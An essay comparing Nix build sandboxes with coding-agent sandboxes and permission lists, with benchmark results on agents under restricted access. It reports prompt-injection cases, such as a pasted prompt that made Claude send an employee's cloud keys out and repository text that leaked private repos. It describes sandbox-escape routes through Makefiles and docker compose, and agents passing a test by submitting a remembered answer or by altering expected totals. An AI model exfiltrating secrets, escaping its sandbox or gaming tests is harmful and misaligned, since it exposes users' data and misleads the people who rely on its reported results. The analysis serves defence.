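Rattle also exposed a mistake in the build of the text editor Vim. The Makefile didn't list a file that every compiled part of Vim includes indirectly. When a change affected that file, Make kept the old compiled parts, while Rattle rebuilt them. The missing declaration did no harm that time, which Spall and colleagues attribute to luck.

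LaForge, by Curtsinger and Barowy, traces builds in more detail. It intercepts system calls, such as those that open files or start other programs, even when they come from programs not named in the build script. If the script has a single gcc command, LaForge separately records the compiler, assembler and linker that gcc starts. For memcached, a widely used caching program, a ten-line script replaced a Makefile of about 151 kilobytes.

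Curtsinger and Barowy built 14 software packages with LaForge, and all 14 passed the same tests as before. Full builds took a median of 16.1% longer than with each project's usual tool. LLVM, a large compiler project, had the longest delay, about six minutes on top of its usual 25. They also rebuilt six of the projects after each of 100 successive changes. For one of the six, SQLite, neither LaForge nor the usual tool could save any work. For the other five, LaForge saved 68.7% of the time that full builds would have taken, and the usual tools, with their handwritten declarations, saved 77.6%.

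These are good results for such short scripts. A similar tool could record an agent's work, since an agent's harness also receives commands one at a time, with no list of those to come. But the records would not protect the user's files. Rattle gets its record of what a command has read only after the command has finished, and Spall and colleagues state that it can't prevent or redirect an access. That is early enough for a rebuild, because nobody needs the information until the next build. If a program reads a cloud key and uploads it, the user can find out from the record which key to replace, but only after the attacker has it.

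Better tracing would not solve this by itself. LaForge pauses a program at many of its system calls, so a tool built the same way could refuse a read. But someone would have to write a rule for which reads to refuse, and tracing is attractive because it needs no such rules. Rattle's method also misses some file accesses, which matters more for security than for builds. On Linux it records accesses by inserting its own code between a program and the standard C library, so it misses programs that make system calls directly, as Go programs typically do. A hostile program could do the same on purpose.

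Spall and colleagues describe two tools that combine records with declarations. One of them, Fac, lets authors declare only some of the inputs. If the list isn't good enough, the build fails, but Fac records what the commands used and applies that record in the next attempt, so running it several times usually produces a working build. This automates the repair that the icat author did by hand. Doing the same with an agent would be risky, because if an attack succeeded during a recorded run, the attacker's reads would go on the list along with the legitimate ones.

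Microsoft's BuildXL can run a command on another machine and send the files it expects the command to need. If the command tries to open a file that isn't there, BuildXL makes it wait and requests the file from the first machine. The command never gets an error, so a wrong prediction only delays it. A person or a program could also use that wait to refuse the request, though BuildXL uses it only to fetch the file.

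### Exceptions to the sandbox

When none of these methods suits a build, someone can make an exception to the sandbox. Nix allows exceptions of varying scope, and the narrowest is an extra path, such as the `/bin/sh` that many installations add to every sandbox. The Nix configuration manual gives the example of a device file for an Nvidia graphics card, which a build might need to run a test on the card. Nix adds only that path, unless the path is in the store, in which case Nix also adds everything it refers to.

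An administrator can instead supply a program that Nix runs before each build, and this program can add paths for that build alone. The derivation doesn't record these paths either.

Another setting, intended mainly for macOS, lets a derivation's author request a path outside the sandbox, but only in locations the administrator has listed. The request is part of the derivation, where other people can find it.

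Relaxed mode is the largest hole in the Nix sandbox, short of turning it off. Authors can mark a derivation with `__noChroot` to request a build without the sandbox. If the administrator has chosen the normal strict mode, Nix refuses to build it. In relaxed mode, Nix runs the build outside the sandbox, where it can use the network and read any file that the operating system's permissions allow. On a typical shared installation, the builder still runs under its own account, so it can't open files that only their owner may read, but many files on a personal computer are readable by other accounts.

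Relaxed mode also removes the sandbox from every fixed-output derivation, marked or not. Download steps have network access in both modes, but they can read very little in strict mode and much of the disk in relaxed mode. A hostile builder could therefore copy private files to an outside server and still pass the hash check by delivering the right download. An administrator who turns on relaxed mode to get one difficult package to build gives this access to every download step on the machine.

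## Why an agent's inputs cannot all be listed beforehand

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop written in Python. The test checks an invoice, and the total comes out one cent too high. In this invented example, the agent finds the cause in four steps:

1. It runs the test. The error message includes the path of a configuration file, `config/billing.toml`.
2. It opens that file and finds that the rounding mode is `default`.
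3. To learn what the default is, it opens the source code of the library that does the shop's money calculations. A comment there mentions that the default changed in the latest version and gives the address of an online issue, a public page where the library's developers discussed the change.
4. It reads the issue, which explains how to get the old rounding back.

The agent then changes one line of the configuration file, and the test passes.

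| Input | What led the agent to it | Could the programmer have declared it at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Python, the test program and the shop's libraries | the need to run the test | yes, by name |
| The failing test and the code it checks | the request | yes, by name |
| `config/billing.toml` | the error message | only by allowing the whole project folder |
| The library's rounding code | the configuration file | only by allowing everything in the library |
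| The online issue | a comment in the library's code | only by allowing the whole website |

The last three inputs are dynamic dependencies, because the agent learned of each one from an earlier result. A programmer who could have listed them individually beforehand would already have known the cause of the bug and had little need for the agent.

Real agents work in a similar way. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) shows a run in which an agent classifies material from a software project. The agent inspects files, searches the code and looks through the project's history until it has enough evidence. It often reads only a few lines of a file.

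Other tasks are easier to plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to pay the bill in a named file, where the agent can tell from the request that it must read the file and send the money. The paper found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agent security, require the agent to change its plan along the way, so it introduced 60 tasks that all do. One defence chose the agent's tools from the request alone, which blocked tools that became necessary later. With this defence, GPT-4o, an older model, completed 8% of tasks, down from 53% without it. Neither set of tasks shows how often people give agents work that requires a change of plan.

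### The chance of a complete list

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents. In its closest comparison, on 110 repair tasks, models averaged between 13 and 54 tool calls per task. Roughly a quarter to a third of their actions were file reads, which works out at about 4 to 15 reads per repair. The number of files opened can be much higher, because one search or test run may open hundreds.

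If a task needs n inputs, and a person foresees each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the list is complete is

P(complete) = pⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person listing a task's inputs beforehand has a 98% chance of foreseeing each one, independently of the others. The list would then be complete about 45% of the time for a task with 40 inputs, and about 2% of the time for a task with 200. To have a 95% chance of a complete list for 200 inputs, the person would need a 99.97% chance of foreseeing each one.

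These figures are too pessimistic because they assume that each input is remembered or forgotten independently. Inputs come in groups, and a person remembers or forgets all of a library's files together. For the same p, a complete list is therefore more likely than the formula predicts. The formula also counts every missing input as a failure, although an agent can often work without one of its inputs.

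### One task, several possible lists

The agent in the shop could have skipped the online issue. It could have read the library's change log, or tried each rounding mode until the total was right. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point in general terms. The permissions an agent needs depend on its plan, so a task has no single correct list. Write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires and G for those the agent holds. The agent can then finish the task if it finds at least one good enough plan for which

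A(π) ⊆ G.

An incomplete list is therefore less of an obstacle than the arithmetic suggests. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) checked 89 command-line tasks under a strict fixed policy, with a short allowlist of network addresses, no administrator rights and only a few writable folders. Of these, 82 could still be solved. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50, and for the other 32 the researchers wrote a different one that kept to the policy.

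Even when a suitable plan exists, the agent may not choose it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. It may also be unclear which plan is preferable, for example when one requires a sensitive local file and another sends information to an outside service.

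Whoever writes the list also has to predict how a particular agent will work. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and solved almost the same share of tasks. The agents in every pair differed measurably on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions or the share of actions spent exploring. These measures count types of action, not individual files, so they are only indirect evidence about inputs. Still, a list written for one model may not work for its replacement.

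### How an agent differs from a build step

A corrected list is less reusable for an agent than for a build step. For example, the address of the online issue will probably be useless for the next bug. Even on the same bug, a second run might need different inputs. Badertdinov and Golubev cite research in which repeated attempts at the same issue differed substantially.

The rest of the list can be reused. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes configuration files, stored with a project, that record which actions an agent may take alone, which need a developer's approval and which are forbidden. If a programmer allows the test command in such a file, it stays allowed for every later task. The programmer therefore has to list new inputs for each bug, but rarely new tools.

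Refusals also affect builds and agents differently. A missing library stopped the icat build. An agent that can't open the online issue might read the change log instead, which would be fine, or it might raise the expected total in the test by one cent, which would make the test pass and leave customers paying too much. Davidovich and colleagues saw some agents retry, some find another route and some give up. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that blocked agents nearly always gathered enough evidence to show that they needed outside help, yet a third of the runs continued until they hit the step limit.

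This weakens one of Saltzer and Schroeder's arguments for denying access by default, which is that somebody soon notices a mistaken refusal. The programmer sees a passing test and may never learn that the agent lacked a permission. The sandbox can record each refusal, but someone then has to work out which refusals mattered.

What an agent reads can also change what it does next. Source code affects a compiler in this way only to a limited extent. An include line in a C file makes the compiler open another file, but the compiler only compiles that file's contents. An agent can read a comment in the money library, open a web page because of it, and then run a command because of text on that page.

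Users often want an agent to act on what it finds while reading. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Prompt injection also relies on the agent acting on text it reads. The paper distinguishes the two by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably identify an instruction's source. If a sandbox automatically allowed every address the agent found in a file, an attacker could get an address allowed by writing it in a comment.

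Finally, nobody knows the agent's correct result beforehand. Nobody knows the exact output of an ordinary build in advance either, but someone who doubts a compiled program can often compile the same source again and compare the results. This comparison is less useful for an agent, because a second run may produce a different repair that is just as good.

A passing test is the nearest substitute for the declared hash of a Nix download, but it is a much weaker check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The repairs came from agents of 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback. Tests can also reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an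 audit of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests with this flaw. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* suggests that this happens because people write such tests to check one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do.

### A language model as many possible programs

Christodorescu and colleagues give a more general reason why nobody can derive an agent's permissions the way they would a phone app's. An app generally has one purpose, which its developer knows. The developer chooses permissions from a set the operating system offers and presents them to the user at installation. Other people can analyse the app's code to check whether it needs the permissions.

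An agent, they argue, has no such developer and no such code. A user who may know nothing about security states the purpose in ordinary language, often leaves things out, and may change the request halfway through. There is no fixed program to analyse, because the language model "represents all possible programs at once". The same model could rename photographs, book a flight or repair the shop's invoices, and it works out the steps as it goes. Software could try to predict the permissions from the request. It would predict them more precisely if it also used everything the agent had read so far, but that material may include text from an attacker.

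*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about permissions that a user grants at installation. These permissions depend on someone knowing beforehand which resources the program will need, but an agent mostly decides what to do as it runs. They may still suit some purposes, such as connecting an agent to a user's account.

The argument is right about agents, but generality alone doesn't cause the difficulty. Nix can run the Python interpreter in a sandbox without trouble, even though the interpreter can run any Python program, because the script exists before the build starts and a person can read it and list what it needs. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of that script is the sequence of tool calls, which is complete only when the work is over.

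Some parts of an agent exist before it runs, so a developer can check them in advance. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists the prompts, tool descriptions, policies and workflow structure. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes an analysis of agent programs that can show which tools and resources each agent can reach, but can't predict a single sequence of calls. In the terms used earlier, this kind of analysis can find A, the set of things the sandbox allows, but not N, the set the task needs. It could show that the shop's agent has a web tool, but not that a rounding error would lead the agent to one particular page.

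The wording of the request also affects how much can be listed beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a browser agent asked to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. That short request is enough to produce a tight list: the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and may do nothing else on the site. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that software can compute an agent's permissions when it assigns the work, because the task arrives as machine-readable text. This works if the text contains the necessary information, but a request to fix a failing test doesn't contain the address of an issue that neither the user nor the agent has heard of.

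### Declaring the stable parts

A useful list can have broad entries instead of naming individual files. In the shop, one entry for the tools and libraries and another for the project folder would have covered everything except the online issue. If broad entries like these cover 36 of the 40 inputs in the earlier illustration, only four remain to be predicted, and the chance of a complete list rises from 45% to 92%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since the inputs outside the broad entries tend to be the hardest to predict.

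Tools are the easiest part to declare. *Nix* (Zwinger, 2026) describes development environments, which give a project its own set of compilers, libraries and programs that check code for mistakes. Many projects already list their tools this way. A development environment normally works by changing environment variables, so a sandbox would still have to hide the rest of the machine. The agent gets many packages it never uses, but they are as harmless as the excess in a Nix closure.

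The library's source code may need an extra entry in the list. Python packages are usually installed as readable source, so the agent in the shop could open the rounding code. A compiled library such as Imlib2 comes without most of its source, so the list would have to include the source archive as well. The archive takes up disk space but exposes no secrets.

A project also tends to download its packages from the same few sites, so the list can name those sites in advance. The agent can then install a new package when a repair needs one, but it can also install anything else published there, including malicious packages. Restricting the agent to the versions and hashes in a lock file blocks most of those unneeded packages, but it also blocks any new package that a repair needs.

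The project folder is a riskier entry. It covers the test, the code and `config/billing.toml`, whichever of them the agent turns out to need, but also any `.env` file with the shop's database password. The programmer could exclude files by name, but a configuration file the agent needs for the rounding mode may also hold a password. Moving real passwords out of the folder and giving the tests dummy ones would solve this better than a longer list of exceptions.

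For online services, the permissions an agent needs can change from one task to the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site for sharing code. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository (a project's stored code and history) that its user can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, text in a public repository caused an agent to publish the contents of private ones. A token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented this. But if the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it needs permission to write. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's permissions adjust as its task evolves.

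An entry can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes separate limits on which tools an agent can see, when it may use them, which files or recipients it may name, how much data comes back and what it may pass on to other agents. The shop's agent could be allowed to read any page on the site that hosts the online issue, but not to post there. It would still be exposed to whatever strangers had written on those pages, and an attacker might still extract data through the addresses the agent requests.

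*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that add-on skills for agents could declare their permissions in advance, as phone apps do. But the permissions in existing systems are coarse. IronClaw, for example, has only four for the tools in its sandbox.

People often grant excess permissions because broad entries are easier to write, even when the inputs are predictable enough to list exactly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, automated procedures whose steps people write in advance, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

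Declared inputs suit narrow, repetitive agents best. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex reran the analyses of published studies. Each study's data and code were in a dedicated folder, with a file that specified which scripts to run and which to skip. The agents could not access other system folders or search the web. This is close to a build step, and the setup is reused across studies, so correcting it once helps with all the later ones. The agents could still install missing software, and the need for it may become apparent only when a script fails to run.

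## The sandboxes coding agents run in, and their cost in completed work

The companies that make coding agents ship one default set of limits for all tasks, with broad entries such as the project folder. Users can change these limits, but the companies don't ask them to list the inputs of each task.

### Default limits

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs and any programs those commands start. According to Anthropic, it is off by default. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in its own namespaces, much as Nix starts a builder. A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against an allowlist before passing the traffic on.

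Codex and the agents built into the code editors Cursor and Zed use similar operating-system features. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The table below gives the default limits on a user's own computer, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on. It draws on Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Cursor's *Terminal*, Zed's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, such as access to a database.

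| | Readable files | Writable files | Network | Outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nix build step** | the closure and any paths an administrator has added | declared output paths, temporary folder | none, with exceptions such as fixed-output derivations | nothing that the builder starts |
| **Claude Code** | nearly the whole computer | working folder, folders the user has added, temporary folder | allowlist that starts empty | file and web tools, local MCP servers, users' own automatic scripts |
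| **Claude Cowork** | mounted folders and the virtual machine's own files | the same, unless the user mounts a folder as read-only | allowlist | the agent's loop, local MCP servers |
| **Cursor** | the whole file system | workspace, temporary folder | built-in allowlist plus the user's own | commands the user has exempted |
| **Zed** | most of the file system | project folders except Git's records, temporary folder | none until the user approves it | every tool except the terminal and web fetching |
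| **Codex** | almost the whole computer | workspace except a few protected folders, temporary folder | none | connectors to online services, MCP servers, browser control |

Cursor's documentation is inconsistent about network access. It describes access as blocked by default, but the default setting for automatic commands allows a built-in list of sites, including GitHub and the main package registries.

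All these products except Cowork let commands read almost everything but restrict writes and network access. Bazel does the same for build steps. This is convenient because the programs, libraries and settings a command needs are scattered across the disk, while its results usually belong in the project folder.

Claude Code also has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so a sandboxed command can read secrets such as cloud keys unless the user has blocked access to them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud keys to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect an attack. Hiding the key file or blocking the outside address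 would have stopped the theft.

Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and follows permission rules, so blocking a file only in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the tool from reading it. A permission rule against reading `/home/ana/.env` blocks both the tool and sandboxed commands. The allowlist for shell commands doesn't limit the built-in web tool. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure when nobody is supervising it. Even then, everything Claude reads goes to the company that runs the model.

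### Settings closer to declared inputs

Both Claude Code and Codex have optional settings that hide more. Claude Code can block sandboxed commands from reading home folders and other places that hold users' files, except the working folders. Codex uses permission profiles, which are named sets of rules for files and network addresses. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies access to the whole disk except the project folder and a minimal set of system paths that common tools need. Another rule can hide every `.env` file in the project.

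Of these settings, this profile is closest to a Nix sandbox. But a Nix derivation specifies exact packages, while OpenAI chooses this profile's minimal set, which contains whatever versions of the tools are on the machine. The profiles are still in beta and don't govern connectors, MCP servers or browser control.

The cloud version of Codex uses a different part of the Nix design. Its setup phase can use the network to install dependencies, much as a fixed-output derivation does, and the agent phase that follows is offline by default. OpenAI makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This arrangement would have supplied the agent in the online shop with the test program and the money library, but someone would have had to turn on internet access for the agent phase to let it read the online issue.

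### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork can expose less of the disk because the user selects the folders it works with. The virtual machine can access only the chosen workspace and a folder of Claude settings on the user's disk. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. Access to each folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete files.

Anthropic chose this design partly because it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users' judgement. Many of the office workers who use Cowork can't judge whether a shell command is safe, though a programmer may be able to. A hijacked agent could still damage any writable files in the workspace.

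The agent's loop originally ran inside the virtual machine too. This was more secure because no outside program had the authority to let a command skip the limits, but Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem, but kept code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security small because the virtual machine still limits which files and addresses the code can reach.

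Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine, because updates to it could break them and some needed to connect to databases or other programs on the user's computer. They now run like any other software the user has installed, so the mounted folders limit the code Claude runs but not these servers.

Isolation also meant that companies' security teams couldn't use their monitoring software to monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

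### Files that other programs run later

Nix collects a builder's output only after the builder has stopped, but a coding agent usually edits the real project folder, so other programs can use its changes immediately.

Zed gives the example of an agent that adds a malicious command to a Makefile. The command runs outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions, when the user next types `make` in an ordinary terminal. In a Rust project, malicious code may run without the user doing anything, because the editor's language server, which checks code as people type, is outside the sandbox and automatically runs some project code.

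Several products therefore protect particular files inside the writable folder. Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions. It also protects Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Zed and Codex make all of Git's records in the project read-only, so an agent has to leave the sandbox to commit its work. None of these rules covers an ordinary Makefile, which an agent may have good reason to edit.

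The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without it, as Nix does with builds, but an administrator can configure Claude Code not to start in that case. Zed may also run commands without the sandbox and show a warning. On Linux systems that lack the necessary features, Cursor prompts the user to approve commands. Codex doesn't run a command if it can't enforce the chosen permission profile.

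### Wrapping an agent with Nix

People who use Nix can build a narrower sandbox themselves. The Nix library jail.nix wraps a packaged program in bubblewrap. The user lists permissions beside the package, such as access to the current folder, the network or one extra path, and Nix produces a script that starts the program under those limits. The jailed-agents project uses jail.nix to package coding agents this way, with a list of tools that the user can extend.

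For the online shop, such a list might contain Python, Git and a search program. Nix can determine the closure of each package, so the wrapper can give the agent access to those tools and the libraries they need while hiding the rest of the user's home folder. The list is plain text, so a colleague can read it before starting the agent. If the agent needs another tool, the user can add it to the list and start again.

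Nix supplies the tools and the configuration, and the Linux kernel enforces the limits using the namespaces that bubblewrap sets up. An equivalent bubblewrap command written by hand, without Nix, would confine the agent just as much.

The user starts the agent after Nix has finished building the wrapper, so the agent doesn't run inside a Nix build. It edits the mounted project folder directly, and Nix doesn't give it an output path or collect its results. An ordinary Nix build would be of little use to an agent whose model runs online, because the agent couldn't contact the model.

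The wrapped agent needs the network to contact its model, but Bubblewrap alone can only turn the network on or off, not permit individual websites, so the user has to turn it on. Without a separate proxy, the agent can read few files but can send them anywhere. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read many files but reach few addresses. Combining the two, so that the agent can read few files and reach few addresses, would better protect a password in the shop's project folder.

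### What the interruption figures measure

Companies have mostly promoted their sandboxes as a way to interrupt users less. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (February 2026) reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and explains that they need approval only to go beyond the sandbox, most often to use the internet.

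Neither figure measures completed tasks or security. A product that automatically approved every command would eliminate all prompts without protecting anything. In Claude Code, the reduction in prompts also depends on the mode. Most sandboxed commands run without approval in one mode and go through the usual approval rules in the other, but both modes place the same limits on files and the network.

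Fewer prompts can still make people safer if they read the remaining ones more carefully. A sandbox can also replace permanently allowing certain commands, which is a worse way to avoid prompts. Cursor explains in *Agent Sandboxing* that users had allowed commands that gave agents more power than intended. Even `find`, which searches for files, can delete files and start other programs. Cursor chose to limit what any command could reach instead of writing more detailed rules about commands.

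### Completed tasks under stricter limits

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich and colleagues, August 2026) measured completed work directly, using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents at a command line. The tasks include compiling software, recovering lost work in Git and setting up a web server, and a program checks each result.

The study covered twelve models, each with a harness. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, for example, and the GPT models in Codex. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

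- **Open:** the agent has root access (full administrator rights), can write anywhere and can use the whole internet.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with no other new limits.
- **Strictest:** the agent also has no way to gain extra rights, can write only to a few folders and can reach only 205 internet domains.

The domains came from the default allowlist for Claude Code's web version, plus the addresses the models needed. Davidovich and colleagues added no domains for particular tasks. All three levels leave every file readable, so the study shows how limits on writing, the network and administrator rights affect how much work agents complete, but not how hiding undeclared files would affect it.

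The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the average cost of one pass through all 89 tasks.

| Model | Open | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9%, $46 | 72.3%, $50 | 74.2%, $59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0%, $25 | 65.2%, $29 | 63.3%, $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9%, $13 | 56.6%, $14 | 53.9%, $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4%, $114 | 60.3%, $136 | 55.1%, $138 |
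| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9%, $123 | 62.9%, $147 | 63.3%, $164 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0%, $316 | 65.9%, $318 | 67.8%, $375 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5%, $215 | 68.2%, $213 | 65.2%, $290 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3%, $25 | 60.3%, $32 | 54.7%, $37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4%, $30 | 59.6%, $36 | 55.8%, $39 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9%, $20 | 45.3%, $30 | 40.4%, $27 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6%, $19 | 46.8%, $35 | 44.2%, $26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0%, $46 | 73.0%, $82 | 74.9%, $123 |

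Every model succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level than at the open one. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%.

These results depend on both the model and the harness. When Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok's harness, the model's success rate at the open level fell from 71.9% to 34.5%. The row for Claude Fable 5 also partly reflects Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters sent about 30% of Fable 5's requests to that model.

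The twelve models' average success rate was about 74% at the open level, 61% without root access and 59% at the strictest level. Most of the loss came from removing root access, before the limits on the network and on writing applied. On a personal computer, a coding agent usually runs as an ordinary user anyway, so the two-point drop between the last two levels may be a better guide to how much a sandbox reduces success there. However, the order of the levels probably makes the later limits look less restrictive, because an ordinary user already can't change most system folders and making them read-only removes little more.

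### Impossible tasks and failed tasks

An agent can fail under a strict policy because no permitted solution exists, or because the agent doesn't find one. Davidovich and colleagues separated these cases by looking for a permitted solution to every task.

They found none for seven tasks. In six, the instructions required writing to a protected location, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh required a file from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and wasn't on the allowlist. These seven tasks account for a little under half of the average loss between the open and strictest levels. Even a more capable agent could not complete them as written unless the policy changed.

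On the other 82 tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. These figures reflect corrections to a few checks that had rejected valid solutions. Most of the loss came from the 32 tasks that needed a different solution because the usual one was blocked. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost of an attempt rose to about 2.6 times its original level. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%.

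An organisation could use this to predict how a policy would affect agents' work. It could run known solutions to typical tasks under the proposed limits before giving any work to an agent. If a solution breaks, that task is likely to become slower, more expensive or impossible.

### How agents responded to refusals

On the 82 tasks with a permitted solution, the share of runs in which the agent gave up early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

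About a third of the runs with complete records at the strictest level had at least one refusal. Runs with network refusals averaged 10.5 of them, and one had 171. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of network refusals were repeated attempts to reach an address that had already failed. Some of these attempts came from agents and some from installers that retry automatically, but the two can't be told apart in the records. Refused file writes were never retried; the error for a read-only folder looks final, whereas a failed connection can look temporary.

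Many agents found workarounds instead. When the allowlist blocked the usual source of packages for R, a statistics language, an agent could get the same packages from another site that was allowed. To measure the effect of such workarounds, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each at the open level and 100 times each at the strictest. On the task that involved compiling a C compiler, success stayed at about 84%, but the median cost rose to 2.9 times that at the open level. On the task that involved an image-recognition program, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. They read all 200 restricted runs and attributed almost all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data.

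A declared toolchain might prevent some of these problems, since the agent would have the compilers and libraries from the start. The study didn't test one. It also didn't tell agents about the sandbox's limits, so each blocked action looked like an ordinary error. Claude Code reports the blocked address to the agent, which might prevent some repeated attempts.

Some detours produced work that nobody else could use. In one statistics task, nearly every run calculated the right averages but failed the test because the agents had installed the necessary software where only their own scripts could find it.

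In the Hugging Face task, by contrast, agents passed in 13 runs even though the policy blocked access to the dataset they were supposed to count. They submitted the exact number the test required, which they may have remembered from training. A user who saw only the test result would not have known that the agent lacked its main input.

### Upkeep

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. But Anthropic's documentation warns that the Claude Code sandbox is not a complete boundary.

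The same documentation lists many tools that fail in the sandbox. Docker doesn't work in it. Most database programs ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to addresses the user has allowed. On macOS, Git can't connect over SSH, a common way to reach a code repository, and several cloud tools reject valid security certificates. On Linux, a sandboxed test can't directly reach a database running elsewhere on the same computer. A programmer may run into several of these problems in one project, even when there is no attack.

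Some commands that fail in the sandbox have narrow fixes, such as adding a writable folder or a permitted address. For others, the suggested fix is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access to files and the network. The usual approval rules still apply, but they may allow the command to run without a prompt.

Anthropic warns that exempting a command from the sandbox can allow more than the user expects. If a user exempts `docker compose`, which starts programs described in a project file, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then have Docker act on it outside.

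## Deriving a permission list from the task

A coding agent's default limits are the same whether its user wants a typo corrected or a database moved. Nix, by contrast, sets up a new sandbox for every build step from that step's derivation. The closest equivalent for an agent is a list of allowed files, commands, addresses and tools. Software computes this list from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code then enforces it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends permissions of this kind. For example, permission to fix a failing test should not include write access to the pipeline, the automated procedure that tests and releases the code.

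### How ClawGuard writes and enforces a list

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, describe a system that does this for OpenClaw, an open agent framework. In their example, the user wants a summary of the three latest blog posts from a page on pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text. The agent should save the summary as `~/reports/summary.md`. ClawGuard handles the request in four steps:

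1. The organisation that runs the agent has already written some standing rules that apply to every task. One forbids access to `~/.ssh/`, the folder that holds a user's login keys.
2. Before the agent calls any tool, ClawGuard gives the agent's own model the request and asks it for the smallest set of rules that would allow the task.
3. The user reviews the proposed rules, edits them if necessary and confirms them. These edits can't remove a standing rule.
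4. ClawGuard checks every later tool call against the rules before the call runs.

For the blog request, the confirmed list looks roughly like this:

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | the pastebin.com page | `.onion` addresses and others from the standing rules |
| **Files** | `~/reports/` | `~/.ssh/` and others from the standing rules |
| **Tools** | fetch a web page, read a file, write a file | run a shell command |

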